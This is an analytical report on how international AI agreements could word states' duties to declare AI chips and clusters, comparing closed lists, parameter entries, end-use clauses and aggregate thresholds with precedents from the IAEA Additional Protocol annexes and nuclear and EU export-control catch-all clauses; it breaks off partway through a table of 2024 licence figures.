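# Closed hardware lists and catch-all clauses in declarations of AI compute

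## What does a state declare, and how can the duty be worded?

Several research groups have proposed international agreements to limit the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Companies train these systems on large numbers of specialized chips, so most of the proposals work by controlling the chips. Governments that agree to such controls must first tell one another what hardware they have. They do this in a declaration, the arms control term for a state's formal report to the other parties or to an international body on the items, sites or activities that an agreement covers.

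How much a state has to declare depends on how the agreement describes the hardware. Negotiators can write a closed list, an annex that names every item a state must declare. Or they can write a catch-all clause, which covers unlisted items based on their use or combined computing power.

No agreement that requires declarations of AI hardware is in force. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Evidence on how each wording performs therefore has to come from imperfect sources. States have filed nuclear and chemical declarations for decades, but these cover uranium and toxic chemicals. National export rules cover the relevant chips, but they bind companies that want a licence from a government, not states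 reporting on themselves to a rival. The draft AI treaties address the exact problem, but they have not been tested against attempts to cheat.

### Who declares and who checks

The declaring state seldom owns most of what it has to report, so it must collect the facts from its companies, universities and agencies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member state has a National Authority for this work. The *Declarations Handbook* (2008), published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, is written mainly for the staff of these offices, who prepare initial, annual and several other kinds of declaration. When India proposed a law to set up its own authority, the tasks included collecting data and checking declarations for accuracy, consistency and completeness, according to the text on the legal database Indian Kanoon. The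 proposal also required people engaged in relevant activities to register. The wording of a declaration duty therefore has to work both between governments and in domestic law, where a plant manager or a data center operator must be able to apply it.

The verifier is the international body or other party that checks the declaration. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) describes reported information as the basis that makes the convention's verification possible. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs to confirm that states are not diverting material to weapons, also gets most of the information it uses from the inspected states, according to its brochure on these inspections. Its staff compare this with their own measurements, satellite images, scientific publications and, to a small extent, information from third parties. As part of this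 work, an inspector compares a facility's books with the state's reports and then confirms that the material is there, which the brochure likens to auditing a bank.

A state's own account is useful even to a verifier who distrusts the state, mainly because a declaration commits the state to claims specific enough to be false. Even an empty entry can do this. Under the additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access, a state with nothing to report under an article should write "nothing to declare" on that line (IAEA, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). Unlike a blank, which could be an oversight, the written phrase is a claim that inspectors can test.

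Proposals for AI give declarations a similar role. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect most existing chips to come under control through declarations that states make when they join. Detection methods would then be used to find any chips that remain hidden. The paper cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them.

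### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the state had to declare. Suppose a state reports 10,000 AI chips at one data center and inspectors count 10,000 there, so the declaration is correct. If the state has another 2,000 chips in a different city that it did not report, the declaration is still correct but incomplete, and it gives inspectors no address for those chips.

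Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq why they need to check that a declaration is complete as well as accurate. For about twenty years the IAEA had concentrated on declared material at declared sites, even in states that had accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. In 1991, the discovery of a secret Iraqi weapons program showed what such checks could miss. Laura Rockwood, a lawyer at the agency for 28 years, argues in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that it had the authority to look further all along. The committee that negotiated the model inspection agreement in 1970 and 1971 had rejected a proposal to confine inspections to material that states reported. Rockwood wrote the paper because some states had begun to dispute this reading. The drafters of an AI agreement could avoid a similar dispute by expressly authorizing the verifier to check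 completeness.

Even with a mandate, it would be hard to verify that a declaration is complete. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, acknowledged in the 1990s that no inspection system can give absolute assurance that a state has no undeclared activities. The agency's recent results show that completeness is much harder to verify than correctness. For 2024, the IAEA reported on 137 states that had both a comprehensive inspection agreement and an additional protocol. It concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61, it could reach this conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating possible undeclared material.

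The same division appears in the AI literature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "declared" to mean self-reported, and separates checking declared uses of computing power from ruling out undeclared ones.

Whether a declaration is complete also depends on how the duty is worded. The IAEA's glossary defines undeclared material as material that a state *is required to declare* but has not. By that logic, a warehouse full of powerful but unlisted chips does not count as undeclared under a closed-list agreement. A declaration that leaves the chips out is complete because the state has no duty to declare them.

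### Chips, clusters and a unit of measurement

Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns anyone who takes the IAEA as a model that AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent to count. A hardware declaration avoids part of this difficulty because chips are physical objects that can be counted. But a chip count does not show what the chips are running, which matters for any duty that depends on use.

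These chips are accelerators, built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed for data centers, such as Nvidia's H100. Others include Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Operators mount several accelerators, often eight, in one server and connect servers into a cluster, which is a set of accelerators placed or networked so that they can work on one task. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

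To compare different chips, an agreement needs a common measure. The one that appears most often comes from US export controls, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets it out in full. Total processing performance (TPP) is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that the chip could perform at its theoretical peak. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula, and a data sheet's figure for operations per second normally includes it already. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies.

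For the H100 the sum is short. The chip performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP.

Hardware can generally handle short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by the bit length puts chips that work with numbers of different sizes on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score counts. The regulation excludes the faster speeds that manufacturers quote for sparse matrices, in which the chip can skip many of the zeros. TPP measures how fast a chip could work, not how much work it has done. The US rules that CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026 still require licence applicants to state the total TPP of each AI item they want to export.

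Large totals are easier to grasp in H100-equivalents. The draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It defines one H100-equivalent as the computing capacity of a single H100, or 15,840 TPP. The version by Scher and colleagues uses 989 trillion operations instead of 990, which gives 15,824. The figures differ by 0.1 percent, but two states using different ones could disagree about whether a cluster very close to a limit exceeds it.

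A measure can also go out of date. Until 2006 the United States rated computers by a formula called composite theoretical performance. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), officials from four departments concluded that the formula no longer suited current computer designs. It gave similar ratings to machines built from cheap, widely available processors and to special-order supercomputers of much greater military significance. Any agreement that puts a formula in its text will probably need a way to revise that formula.

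### Four wordings of one duty

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an agreement must specify which types of chip count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that states would designate certain products as "AI chips" and exclude the rest, as US export controls do. That is one option among several. Negotiators could word the same duty in at least four ways, and a model sentence for each (none comes from an actual treaty) makes the differences visible:

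1. A list of named models: *Each Party shall declare every Nvidia H100, Nvidia GB200 and Google TPU v6e on its territory.*
2. A parameter entry: *Each Party shall declare every chip on its territory with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more.*
3. An end-use clause: *Each Party shall declare all computing hardware on its territory that anyone uses, or intends to use, to train AI models.*
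4. An aggregate threshold: *Each Party shall declare every site or cluster on its territory whose accelerators together exceed 16 H100-equivalents.*

The list of named models and the parameter entry are both closed lists, as are the annexes that govern some nuclear declarations. A named list identifies items by product name, while a parameter entry identifies them by measurable properties and so also covers chips developed after negotiators wrote it. The main paragraph of 3A090, the US parameter entry for AI chips, covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimeter is high enough. The entry also includes a non-numerical test, exempting chips below 4,800 that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centers.

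An end-use clause covers chips according to what they are used for, so the same chip may be declarable in one building and not in the next. An aggregate threshold applies to a total, such as the 16 H100-equivalents in Scher and colleagues' draft, rather than to individual chips. It still needs a rule about which chips count toward that total.

Real rules often mix these forms. In 2022 the United States extended its export controls to items for "supercomputer" end uses, which sounds like a test of purpose alone. But the definition of a supercomputer, which the accounting firm KPMG quotes in its summary of the rule, turns on a total: 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing capacity, or 200 of 32-bit, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.)

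Four invented holders of hardware show how far the model sentences diverge.

| Holder | Named models | Parameter entry | End-use clause | Aggregate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University with 24 H100s in one building, running climate simulations | Declare | Declare | Nothing owed | Declare |
| Company with 200 chips of a new design, 4,000 TPP each, in one cluster, training a language model | Nothing owed | Nothing owed | Declare | Declare |
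| Clinic with one H100, training a model to read scans | Declare | Declare | Declare | Nothing owed |
| Dealer with 1,000 boxed H100s in a warehouse | Declare | Declare | Depends on the buyers' plans | Declare |

Under a closed list, the state can leave the company's cluster out of its declaration without breaking any rule, even though the cluster comes to 800,000 TPP, or about 50 H100-equivalents, and the company is using it to train an AI model. Lowering the parameter to 1,600 would bring the cluster in, along with many weaker chips. The end-use clause is hard to apply to the dealer, since the state would have to find out what customers intend to do with hardware they have not yet bought.

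### Three tests

One test of a wording is whether the officials who prepare the declaration can tell what belongs in it. Scher and colleagues note that treaties often contain numerical caps because these prevent disputes over the meaning of looser language. Their example is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A vague duty also makes the verifier's job harder, because an inspector who finds an unreported cluster may be unable to tell whether the state was hiding it or had read the clause differently in good faith.

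The second test is how easily a state can evade the duty. A state can hide a data center whatever the treaty says, so outright concealment is of little use in comparing wordings. This test instead concerns the evasion routes that a particular wording opens up, such as buying a chip that falls just below a parameter, splitting a cluster into pieces that each stay under the threshold, or describing a training run as something else. Some of these routes involve lying, but others are lawful, which is arguably worse because the other parties then have no violation to complain of.

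The last test is whether a verifier can check that a declaration is complete. To notice an omission, the verifier needs an independent record to compare with the declaration, and the wording of the duty determines which records are useful. If the duty covers every H100, a verifier with access to Nvidia's sales records could compare the number shipped to a country with the number declared. If the duty covers hardware used for training, the same records would show how many chips had arrived, but not how many the state had to declare.

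## How does the closed list in nuclear declarations work?

The discovery of Iraq's secret program led the IAEA's member states to negotiate wider reporting duties. In May 1997 the agency's Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol, the standard text for additional protocols, which states adopt voluntarily. It contains two closed lists, Annex I and Annex II. Diplomats negotiated the text in Committee 24, and *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces their disputes through the meeting records. Much of the argument was about the criteria for listing an item, which anyone drafting a list of AI hardware would also have to decide.

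### Two lists and two kinds of report

Annex I lists fifteen activities. Fourteen are kinds of manufacturing, and the other is the construction of hot cells, which are shielded rooms where operators handle radioactive material by remote control. The manufacturing entries include centrifuge rotor tubes (the spinning cylinders that separate uranium isotopes), reactor control rods and nuclear-grade graphite. Article 2.a.(iv) requires a state to describe the "scale of operations" at each location engaged in one of these activities. The older inspection agreements focus on nuclear material, so they generally did not cover a factory that makes rotor tubes, which may never have any uranium on site.

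Some definitions are parameter entries, so a plant manager can determine by measurement whether an item meets them. Graphite counts if its purity is better than 5 parts per million boron equivalent and its density is above 1.50 grams per cubic centimeter. A hot cell counts if it has a volume of at least six cubic meters, shielding equal to half a meter of dense concrete, and equipment for remote operation.

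A closed list can settle whether a factory belongs in a declaration, but the requirements for what the state must say about it are much less exact. An early draft asked for annual production and production capacity. The United States wanted enough detail to reveal a large gap between the two, because a gap might indicate undeclared work. Germany answered that order-of-magnitude estimates would be enough, and Belgium warned that companies would be reluctant to release production figures. The chairman settled on "scale of operations", and the committee never discussed what the words meant. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the delegates agreed only that the data did not have to be precise.

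Annex II lists equipment and non-nuclear materials, from complete reactors to plants that produce heavy water, with 42 pages of detailed definitions. Committee 24 spent little time on the list because it came almost ready-made from the Trigger List of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls and also use a catch-all. Under Article 2.a.(ix), a state reports the identity, quantity, date and intended location in the receiving country of every listed item it exports. It does not routinely report imports, but must confirm one if the IAEA asks.

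In early 1992 the IAEA's staff proposed that states report their stocks and domestic production of sensitive equipment as well as exports and imports. Japan opposed the whole proposal, Canada objected to reporting production, and the United States objected to reporting production or stocks. Within months the staff had dropped production and stocks. Imports remained in dispute for years, partly because many countries did not license equipment imports, so their governments had no ready records of them. The compromise was that states would confirm imports on request.

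Annex II covers the movement of equipment, and neither annex requires an inventory of what a state already has. If an AI agreement copied this model, the other parties would learn about new shipments of chips, but not about the millions already installed. To cover those, its drafters would have to add the inventory requirement that governments rejected in 1992.

### Matching two reports on one transfer

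The export and import duties let the agency compare two governments' accounts of the same shipment. Suppose State A ships a reactor pressure vessel to State B in February. The protocol in force for thirteen European states since 2004, published as the IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (2005), requires quarterly export reports, so State A's report on the vessel is due within sixty days of the end of March. If the agency asks State B about the vessel, State B has sixty days to answer.

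Under the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), a unique reference links the two reports. It consists of the state's name, the declaration number and the entry number. If the vessel is entry 22 in State A's declaration 13, State B cites "State A, 13-22" in its reply. The agency can then compare quantities and dates, and follow up on that specific entry if State B denies that the vessel arrived.

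State B's officials will probably have to ask a company first. The United States wrote the protocol's lists into its own rules, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Deadlines for Submission of Reports and Amendments* (2012) gives importers thirty days from the Commerce Department's notice to file a confirmation.

The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1998) originally required the importing state to confirm information provided "in accordance with paragraph (a) above". But paragraph (a) of a state's own protocol covers that state's own exports, so read literally, the clause referred to the wrong country's report. A correction sheet replaced the phrase with a reference to information provided "by another State".

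IAEA analysts compare export declarations with import declarations. In *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, Goodman and Stern describe this cross-checking as a basic method that has helped to detect anomalies. The agency can also use an exporter's report to learn about a state that has no additional protocol and so files no such reports. Analysts also look for exports that appear in public trade data but not in any declaration.

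The method's weakness is that an importing state has nothing to confirm until the exporting state reports a shipment. If the exporter leaves the shipment out, or has no protocol, the agency has to learn of it from another source, such as trade data. It can then write to either government about the inconsistency and request access if the answer does not resolve it. The matching also works only for items on the list, so two honest governments could trade large amounts of unlisted equipment without producing any reports to match.

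### "Especially designed or prepared"

Many entries in Annex II apply only to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for a nuclear purpose. The phrase comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows states to supply such equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only if the material it processes, uses or produces is under inspection.

The entry for reactor pressure vessels shows how the phrase works. The US version, which has "specially" instead of "especially", covers metal vessels that were designed or prepared to contain the core of a nuclear reactor and can withstand the operating pressure of the reactor's primary coolant. An engineer can test whether a vessel withstands that pressure, but a vessel built for a chemical plant might also pass. The requirement that the vessel was designed or prepared for a reactor core excludes such equipment. *Reflecting on the Annexes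 to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew 2022) explains that the drafters used the phrase to confine entries like this one to items with a nuclear use.

Because the entries cover items "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, officials cannot identify a listed item by measuring it and have to know what its maker intended. This is usually easy for a reactor vessel, since the drawings and the order will name the reactor. It is harder for valves, compressors and other parts that resemble ordinary industrial equipment. In January 1997, when Belgium proposed limiting all the export reports to items especially designed or prepared for nuclear uses, American delegates objected that expressions such as "designed for" and "intended for" set a subjective test that depended on the exporting country's motives or beliefs. They preferred technical parameters. The committee did not adopt Belgium's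 general limit, but the phrase stayed in the individual entries, which had come from the Trigger List.

A similar argument arose over Annex I. One draft gave two alternative wordings in brackets, centrifuges "capable of" enriching nuclear material or centrifuges "for" enriching it. The United States wanted to include machines that separate other, lighter isotopes if someone could adapt them for uranium. Germany replied that governments could not be expected to recognize every non-nuclear technology that someone might adapt. Canada then proposed a new list that dropped both phrases and referred to the definitions in Annex II.

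Heavy water, which some reactors need, caused more trouble. If the entry covered only heavy water "for nuclear reactor use", a country with a heavy water plant but no such reactor could say it had nothing to report. The committee removed those words from Annex I, although they remained in the Annex II definition. Australia then put on record its understanding that the duty covered heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite made for any purpose. Germany answered that not being very explicit about details sometimes helped consensus. Two states could thus accept the same closed list while disagreeing about what it required.

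The closed list depends less on purpose than an end-use clause does. "Especially designed or prepared" refers to the intentions of whoever made or modified the item, which leave traces in drawings, contracts and test records. An end-use clause refers to the user's intentions, which can change after delivery without any change to the equipment. The data center exemption in the US chip entry is closer to the nuclear wording, since it depends on how the chip was designed and marketed. A government can check a manufacturer's brochures more easily than a customer's plans, although the manufacturer can rewrite those brochures.

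### Beryllium, boron-10 and tritium

The longest dispute over Annex I was about the production of beryllium, boron-10 and tritium. Beryllium reflects neutrons back into a reactor's core. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons, so manufacturers use it in control rods. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, increases the yield of some nuclear weapons. All three also have non-nuclear uses. The IAEA's staff included production of all three in the list they sent to the committee in 1996, but Canada omitted it from its list of January 1997.

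Greece, Sweden, Austria and Finland wanted to restore beryllium to the list as a sign of a state's manufacturing capacity. Opponents, including Japan and the United States, pointed out that reactor builders could use other reflectors, even water. On tritium, Japan argued that a state could not build a hydrogen bomb without first having an atomic bomb, so a system that prevented the first step did not need to cover the second. Australia and others answered that tritium is also used to boost ordinary fission weapons, and that a reasonably competent newcomer could manage this.

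Richard Hooper, then director of the IAEA's Division of Concepts and Planning, told the committee that the aim of Annex I had been to identify every known process for obtaining nuclear material and then find indicators of each. Some indicators were "necessary and sufficient conditions for the presence of a process producing nuclear material", while others were only suggestive. Hooper put beryllium in the weaker group because a state could achieve the same effects without it. He said boron-10 was important for preventing accidental chain reactions, but it had other uses and did not necessarily imply anything non-peaceful. The existence of tritium, by contrast, was enough to show that there was nuclear material somewhere.

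The two halves of Hooper's stronger category serve different purposes in a declaration. A complete declaration of a *necessary* item can rule a process out, because a state that truly has none of the item cannot be running the process. Finding a *sufficient* item proves that the process exists, so the verifier wastes little time on innocent owners. Beryllium is neither necessary nor sufficient. Tritium does well on sufficiency, as evidence of nuclear material, but it is not necessary, because a state can build a simple fission weapon without it.

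The committee still left out all three. According to the official record, the chairman said the materials had not attracted enough support and encouraged states to report them voluntarily. The case for tritium was strong on Hooper's reasoning, but Japan, Canada and France had opposed it, which shows that a place on a negotiated list depends on votes as well as evidence.

### Hooper's distinction and AI hardware

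For an AI agreement, the process of interest would be training a very large model. Accelerators are nearly necessary for this, because a developer using ordinary processors would need so many more of them that training would be impractical at the largest scale. Accelerators are not sufficient evidence of training, however, because the same chips can also run a finished model for its users. A declaration of accelerators will therefore always include many that nobody is using for training.

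Networking gear is a weaker indicator. A large training run divides one computation among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the cluster needs a fast network, but it doesn't need any particular product. If a list named one type of switch, a developer could buy another, just as a reactor builder can replace beryllium. Scientific supercomputers and cloud services also use fast networks, so finding one is only weak evidence of a large training run.

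Power equipment is even less useful for identifying AI sites. Every large cluster needs transformers and cooling, but so do steelworks and big hospitals. If states had to declare every large transformer, their declarations would be long and list few AI sites.

This suggests putting accelerators on the mandatory list and treating the other equipment as supporting evidence. A large power connection at a site with no declared chips would be a good reason to ask questions, even if the state had no duty to declare the transformer. Power, fast networking and a large number of accelerators in one building are much stronger evidence together than any of them alone, which is one argument for an aggregate threshold.

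Drafters could also copy Annex I's method of listing activities. Mayhew describes the annex's entries as key chokepoints in the production of weapons-usable material. An AI equivalent might cover the manufacture of accelerators and their specialized memory, and the assembly of AI servers. Far fewer sites make these products than use them, so a state could identify the production sites more easily. Such a list would show where new hardware comes from but would again miss existing stocks.

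### When the entries go out of date

Annex II also shows how a detailed list becomes outdated when nobody updates it. Entry 1.7 covers primary coolant pumps, which circulate coolant through a reactor. Mayhew explains in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* that the definition covers pumps certified to "NC-1 or equivalent standards". NC-1 refers to a section of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code, which the society has revised since 1997. States that rely on the old standard may leave out pumps that newer codes cover, or report pumps that newer codes have dropped.

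A company might export a reactor pump certified under a recent code. If Annex II is *prescriptive*, its technical details limit what a state must report. Officials must then decide whether the new certificate is equivalent to NC-1, and they need not report the pump if it is not. If the list is *illustrative*, the details are only examples, and the state should report any primary coolant pump especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, whatever its certificate. Mayhew leaves the choice to a future group of experts. The IAEA's guidelines do not settle it either, since only the protocol is binding. In them, the agency urges states that are unsure whether to declare something to contact it informally.

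Under the prescriptive reading, officials know where their duty ends, but the list covers less and less as industry adopts new standards. The illustrative reading allows the list to cover those new standards, but officials can no longer find the limits of their duty in the text, and the entry starts to work like a catch-all clause. A chip entry that relied on a particular benchmark or number format could have the same problem within a few years. Drafters can at least avoid uncertainty about which reading applies by stating the one they intend.

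The protocol's drafters expected the annexes to need revision. Article 16(b) lets the Board amend them on the advice of a working group of experts that any member state may join. Amendments take effect four months after the Board adopts them and don't need each state's approval. Some governments had wanted a veto or a vote in the agency's full membership, but the committee chose a faster procedure. Nobody had formally proposed an amendment by 2023, according to Goodman and Stern, although the Nuclear Suppliers Group had amended the Trigger List thirteen times since the agency first borrowed it.

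Annex II has gaps. For example, it covers electromagnetic separators for enriching uranium, but not the systems that convert uranium into the compound these machines use as feedstock. A committee that met from 2005 to 2007 considered updating the annexes but could not agree on a recommendation on any subject, which Mayhew attributes to its political character. Goodman and Stern add that the long delay has made the simplified procedure look like a significant hurdle. An easy amendment procedure was evidently not enough to keep the annexes current. Since chips change much faster than reactors, an AI agreement would probably need fixed dates for reviewing its list as well.

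### Duties that rest on no list

Article 2 also requires states to make declarations that do not depend on any list of equipment, and several of these requirements could cover things that the drafters of the annexes had not thought of.

A state must describe and give the location of research and development related to the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, authorizes or controls, even if the work involves no nuclear material. The duty depends on the subject of the research, so a laboratory working on a new enrichment method falls under it even if none of its equipment appears in Annex II. For private research without such a link to the state, the duty covers only enrichment, reprocessing and the processing of certain wastes, and the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information. Governments know less about what private companies are doing, which would be an even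 greater problem with AI.

The state must also provide a map of each nuclear site and a general description of every building on it, including the building's use and, if the use does not make them obvious, its contents. Officials therefore do not have to decide which buildings are relevant. A similar rule for declared data centers would cover a hall full of unlisted chips on the same site. It would not cover a hall in another town, although the nuclear protocol also lets the agency ask about activities elsewhere that it believes may be connected to a site.

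A more open-ended provision covers information about a facility's operations. The IAEA identifies what information would make its inspections more effective or efficient, and the state can agree or refuse to provide it. The IAEA can identify different information as it learns more, without an amendment to the protocol. But the provision is of little help against a state with something to hide, because that state can refuse.

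Article 2 includes an aggregate threshold for uranium that is not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment. A state reports each location that holds more than ten metric tons. If smaller holdings of more than one ton each together exceed ten tons, the state also reports their total. Successive exports to the same country for non-nuclear uses are likewise added up over a year, so an exporter cannot avoid a report by sending several small loads. These rules make it harder to avoid reporting by splitting up material, but they don't prevent it. A state must report the total for eleven depots with two tons each (22 tons), but not for thirty depots with 0.9 tons each (27 tons).

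## How do catch-all clauses work in export control?

A state that cannot buy a listed item can sometimes buy the tools to make it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose Trigger List became Annex II, saw this happen in the early 1990s. The group's own history, reissued as the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), describes a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that acquired goods that the group's guidelines did not cover and used them to build items on the Trigger List. The history does not name the state, but the description fits Iraq. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*, such purchases made up a large part of the state's secret program. The goods were dual-use, meaning they had civilian as well as weapons uses. For example, a machine tool that cuts centrifuge parts can also cut parts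 for car engines.

In 1992 the group responded with a second list, the Dual-Use List, in Part 2 of its guidelines. The group did not add a catch-all clause until 2004, at a meeting in Göteborg, Sweden.

The United States had used catch-alls since the early 1980s. In *"Catch All" Controls*, Nilsson (2000) explains the reasons from inside the Commerce Department. In the 1970s, officials realized they could not stop buyers from making weapons of mass destruction with ordinary goods that needed no licence. The first US catch-alls covered nuclear uses. The government adopted broader rules after discovering that Iraq had used low-level dual-use goods for missiles and chemical and biological weapons.

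Those rules also made it easier to shorten the lists. As the Cold War ended, the United States removed many goods from control, and the number of individual licences it processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to fewer than 13,000 in 1999. Nilsson presents the catch-all as a way to balance this freer trade against the risk of proliferation. Drafters of an AI agreement could similarly combine a short list of accelerators with a catch-all for everything else.

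Catch-alls can also cover products just outside a list's technical limits. The Nuclear Suppliers Group calls its Trigger List illustrative but its Dual-Use List "definitive", and it words the dual-use entries narrowly. A definitive list does not control a product slightly outside a limit, even if the limit is in the wrong place. In a review from 2010 to 2013, the group raised the maximum diameter in its centrifuge entries from 400 to 650 millimeters. It did not make a matching change to the dual-use entry for composite tubes, which can serve as centrifuge rotors, until 2022 or later. For about a decade, only a catch-all could cover a general-purpose tube 500 millimeters wide, although the group already knew that centrifuges could be that large.

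### The Göteborg clause

The catch-all clause is paragraph 5 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023). Under it, governments should write a licence requirement for certain unlisted items into their own law. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies the requirement according to its own licensing practice. An unlisted item needs a licence if it meets a description with several phrases, each of which widens or narrows the requirement.

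The clause applies to items that "are or may be intended" for the use in question. It doesn't specify whose intention counts. Usually it will be the intention of the buyer or a later recipient, since a company that sells pumps, for example, seldom plans to build a bomb itself. The words "or may be" mean that officials don't have to prove a plan. Read literally, they would cover almost any industrial equipment, so the clause's scope depends heavily on how serious a possibility national law requires.

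The phrase "in their entirety or in part" applies to mixed orders. If a trading company orders a hundred vacuum pumps, ninety for a food factory and ten for a weapons laboratory, the whole order needs a licence. The use need only be "in connection with" the forbidden activity, so the clause also covers a furnace or a test instrument that never becomes part of a weapon.

The activity is a "nuclear explosive activity", which paragraph 3 defines as work on a nuclear explosive device or its components, from research and design to testing and maintenance. Paragraph 2, the basic principle for listed items, is broader. Under it, suppliers should not authorize transfers for nuclear explosive activities or for an "unsafeguarded nuclear fuel-cycle activity", which means work on reactors, enrichment plants and similar facilities that have no obligation to accept IAEA inspection. Paragraph 2 also covers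 the risk of nuclear terrorism. Paragraph 5 mentions neither such facilities nor terrorism.

The difference would matter if a state wanted compressors for an uninspected enrichment plant and said the plant would make reactor fuel. If the compressors are on the Dual-Use List, the supplier should refuse. If they are not, paragraph 5 applies only if the supplier's government can connect the plant to a weapon. That government could argue that the enriched uranium "may be" meant for one, but the buyer's government would dispute this. Paragraph 8 lets suppliers apply the guidelines to additional items at their discretion, so a cautious government can still require a licence, though other governments don't have to do the same.

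This gap is long-standing. Paragraph 5 has the same wording in the 2023 text as in the earlier edition reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019). The IAEA published the newest revision, Rev.13, on 21 April 2026. In a presentation the following month, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) still listed catch-all controls as paragraph 5 and described only one recent change to the Dual-Use List, which concerned turboexpanders, a type of cooling machinery.

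An end-use clause for AI would have the same limitation, because it would cover only the activities its drafters name. If the clause named only training AI models, a state would not have to declare unlisted chips that only run finished models, although an operator could switch many of those chips to training later.

### What the exporter must know

Exporters often cannot tell what a buyer intends, so national laws specify what triggers the licence requirement. The three common triggers are that the exporter knows about the forbidden use, has grounds to suspect it, or is told about it by the authorities.

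Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) is a catch-all clause for items that are not on the control list. It covers uses connected with weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. If a European manufacturer receives an order for unlisted vacuum pumps and is aware that they are for such a use, it must notify its national authority, which decides whether the sale needs a licence.

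More often, the manufacturer will have only suspicions. The buyer may refuse the usual installation service or give a delivery address that belongs to a freight company. Article 4(3) lets each member state require a licence when an exporter has "grounds for suspecting" a forbidden use. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), sixteen of the 27 states have adopted this trigger, although Belgium has done so only for Flanders and Wallonia. The other eleven include Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands. An Austrian manufacturer with grounds for suspicion therefore needs a licence for the pumps, while a German one with the same evidence does not unless it learns more or hears from the authorities.

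The third trigger is an informed notice, in which an authority tells an exporter that an unlisted item now needs a licence. The requirement then applies regardless of what the exporter knows. *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009*, the predecessor of the current EU regulation, included this trigger in Article 4(1), and the current regulation keeps it.

American law, as Nilsson described it in 2000, differs by treating a form of suspicion as knowledge. An exporter who "knows" that an item is for use in weapons of mass destruction must apply for a licence, whether or not the item is on the control list, and "knows" also covers an exporter with reason to believe this. The Commerce Department published examples of "red flags" to help companies recognize doubtful orders, including an order for a high-performance computer from a small bakery.

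American exporters complained that they did not know which buyers and uses worried the government, so officials set up the "is informed" process. An exporter could ask about a proposed sale and receive an answer by letter, or the government could publish a buyer's name and the restrictions on it in the Federal Register. After publication, the law treated all exporters as informed. The government can also issue a notice about a product, as it did in 2025 with Nvidia's H20 chip.

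Notices can replace the exporter's judgment altogether. Another provision of the EU regulation lets a member state control goods that are on another member state's national control list. The law firm Bird & Bird's *New EU export controls* points out that exporters have no duty to investigate under this provision. They need a licence only if the authority tells them so.

### How often states use the clause

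Catch-alls cover a very wide range of goods but produce few licences. Nilsson estimated that more than 95 percent of US exports were items that the export rules covered but the control list did not name, which are the items a catch-all usually affects. In Europe, the member-state figures in the staff data behind the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) add up to 161 licences granted for unlisted items in 2024, worth about €263 million. In the same year, the member states granted 18,549 individual export licences, or about 115 for every licence for an unlisted item.

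The distribution is very uneven. The Czech Republic granted 48 of the 161, while Germany, which issued 5,924 individual licences, reported none. France granted only 13, but these accounted for more than half the total value. Some of the variation may come from how authorities record their decisions, since the Commission notes that national practices differ.

Combining these data with the list of states that have adopted the suspicion trigger gives a rough idea of its effect.

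| Licences granted in 2024 | 16 states with a suspicion trigger | 11 states without one |
|---|---|---|
| Individual export licences | 6,386 | 12,163 |
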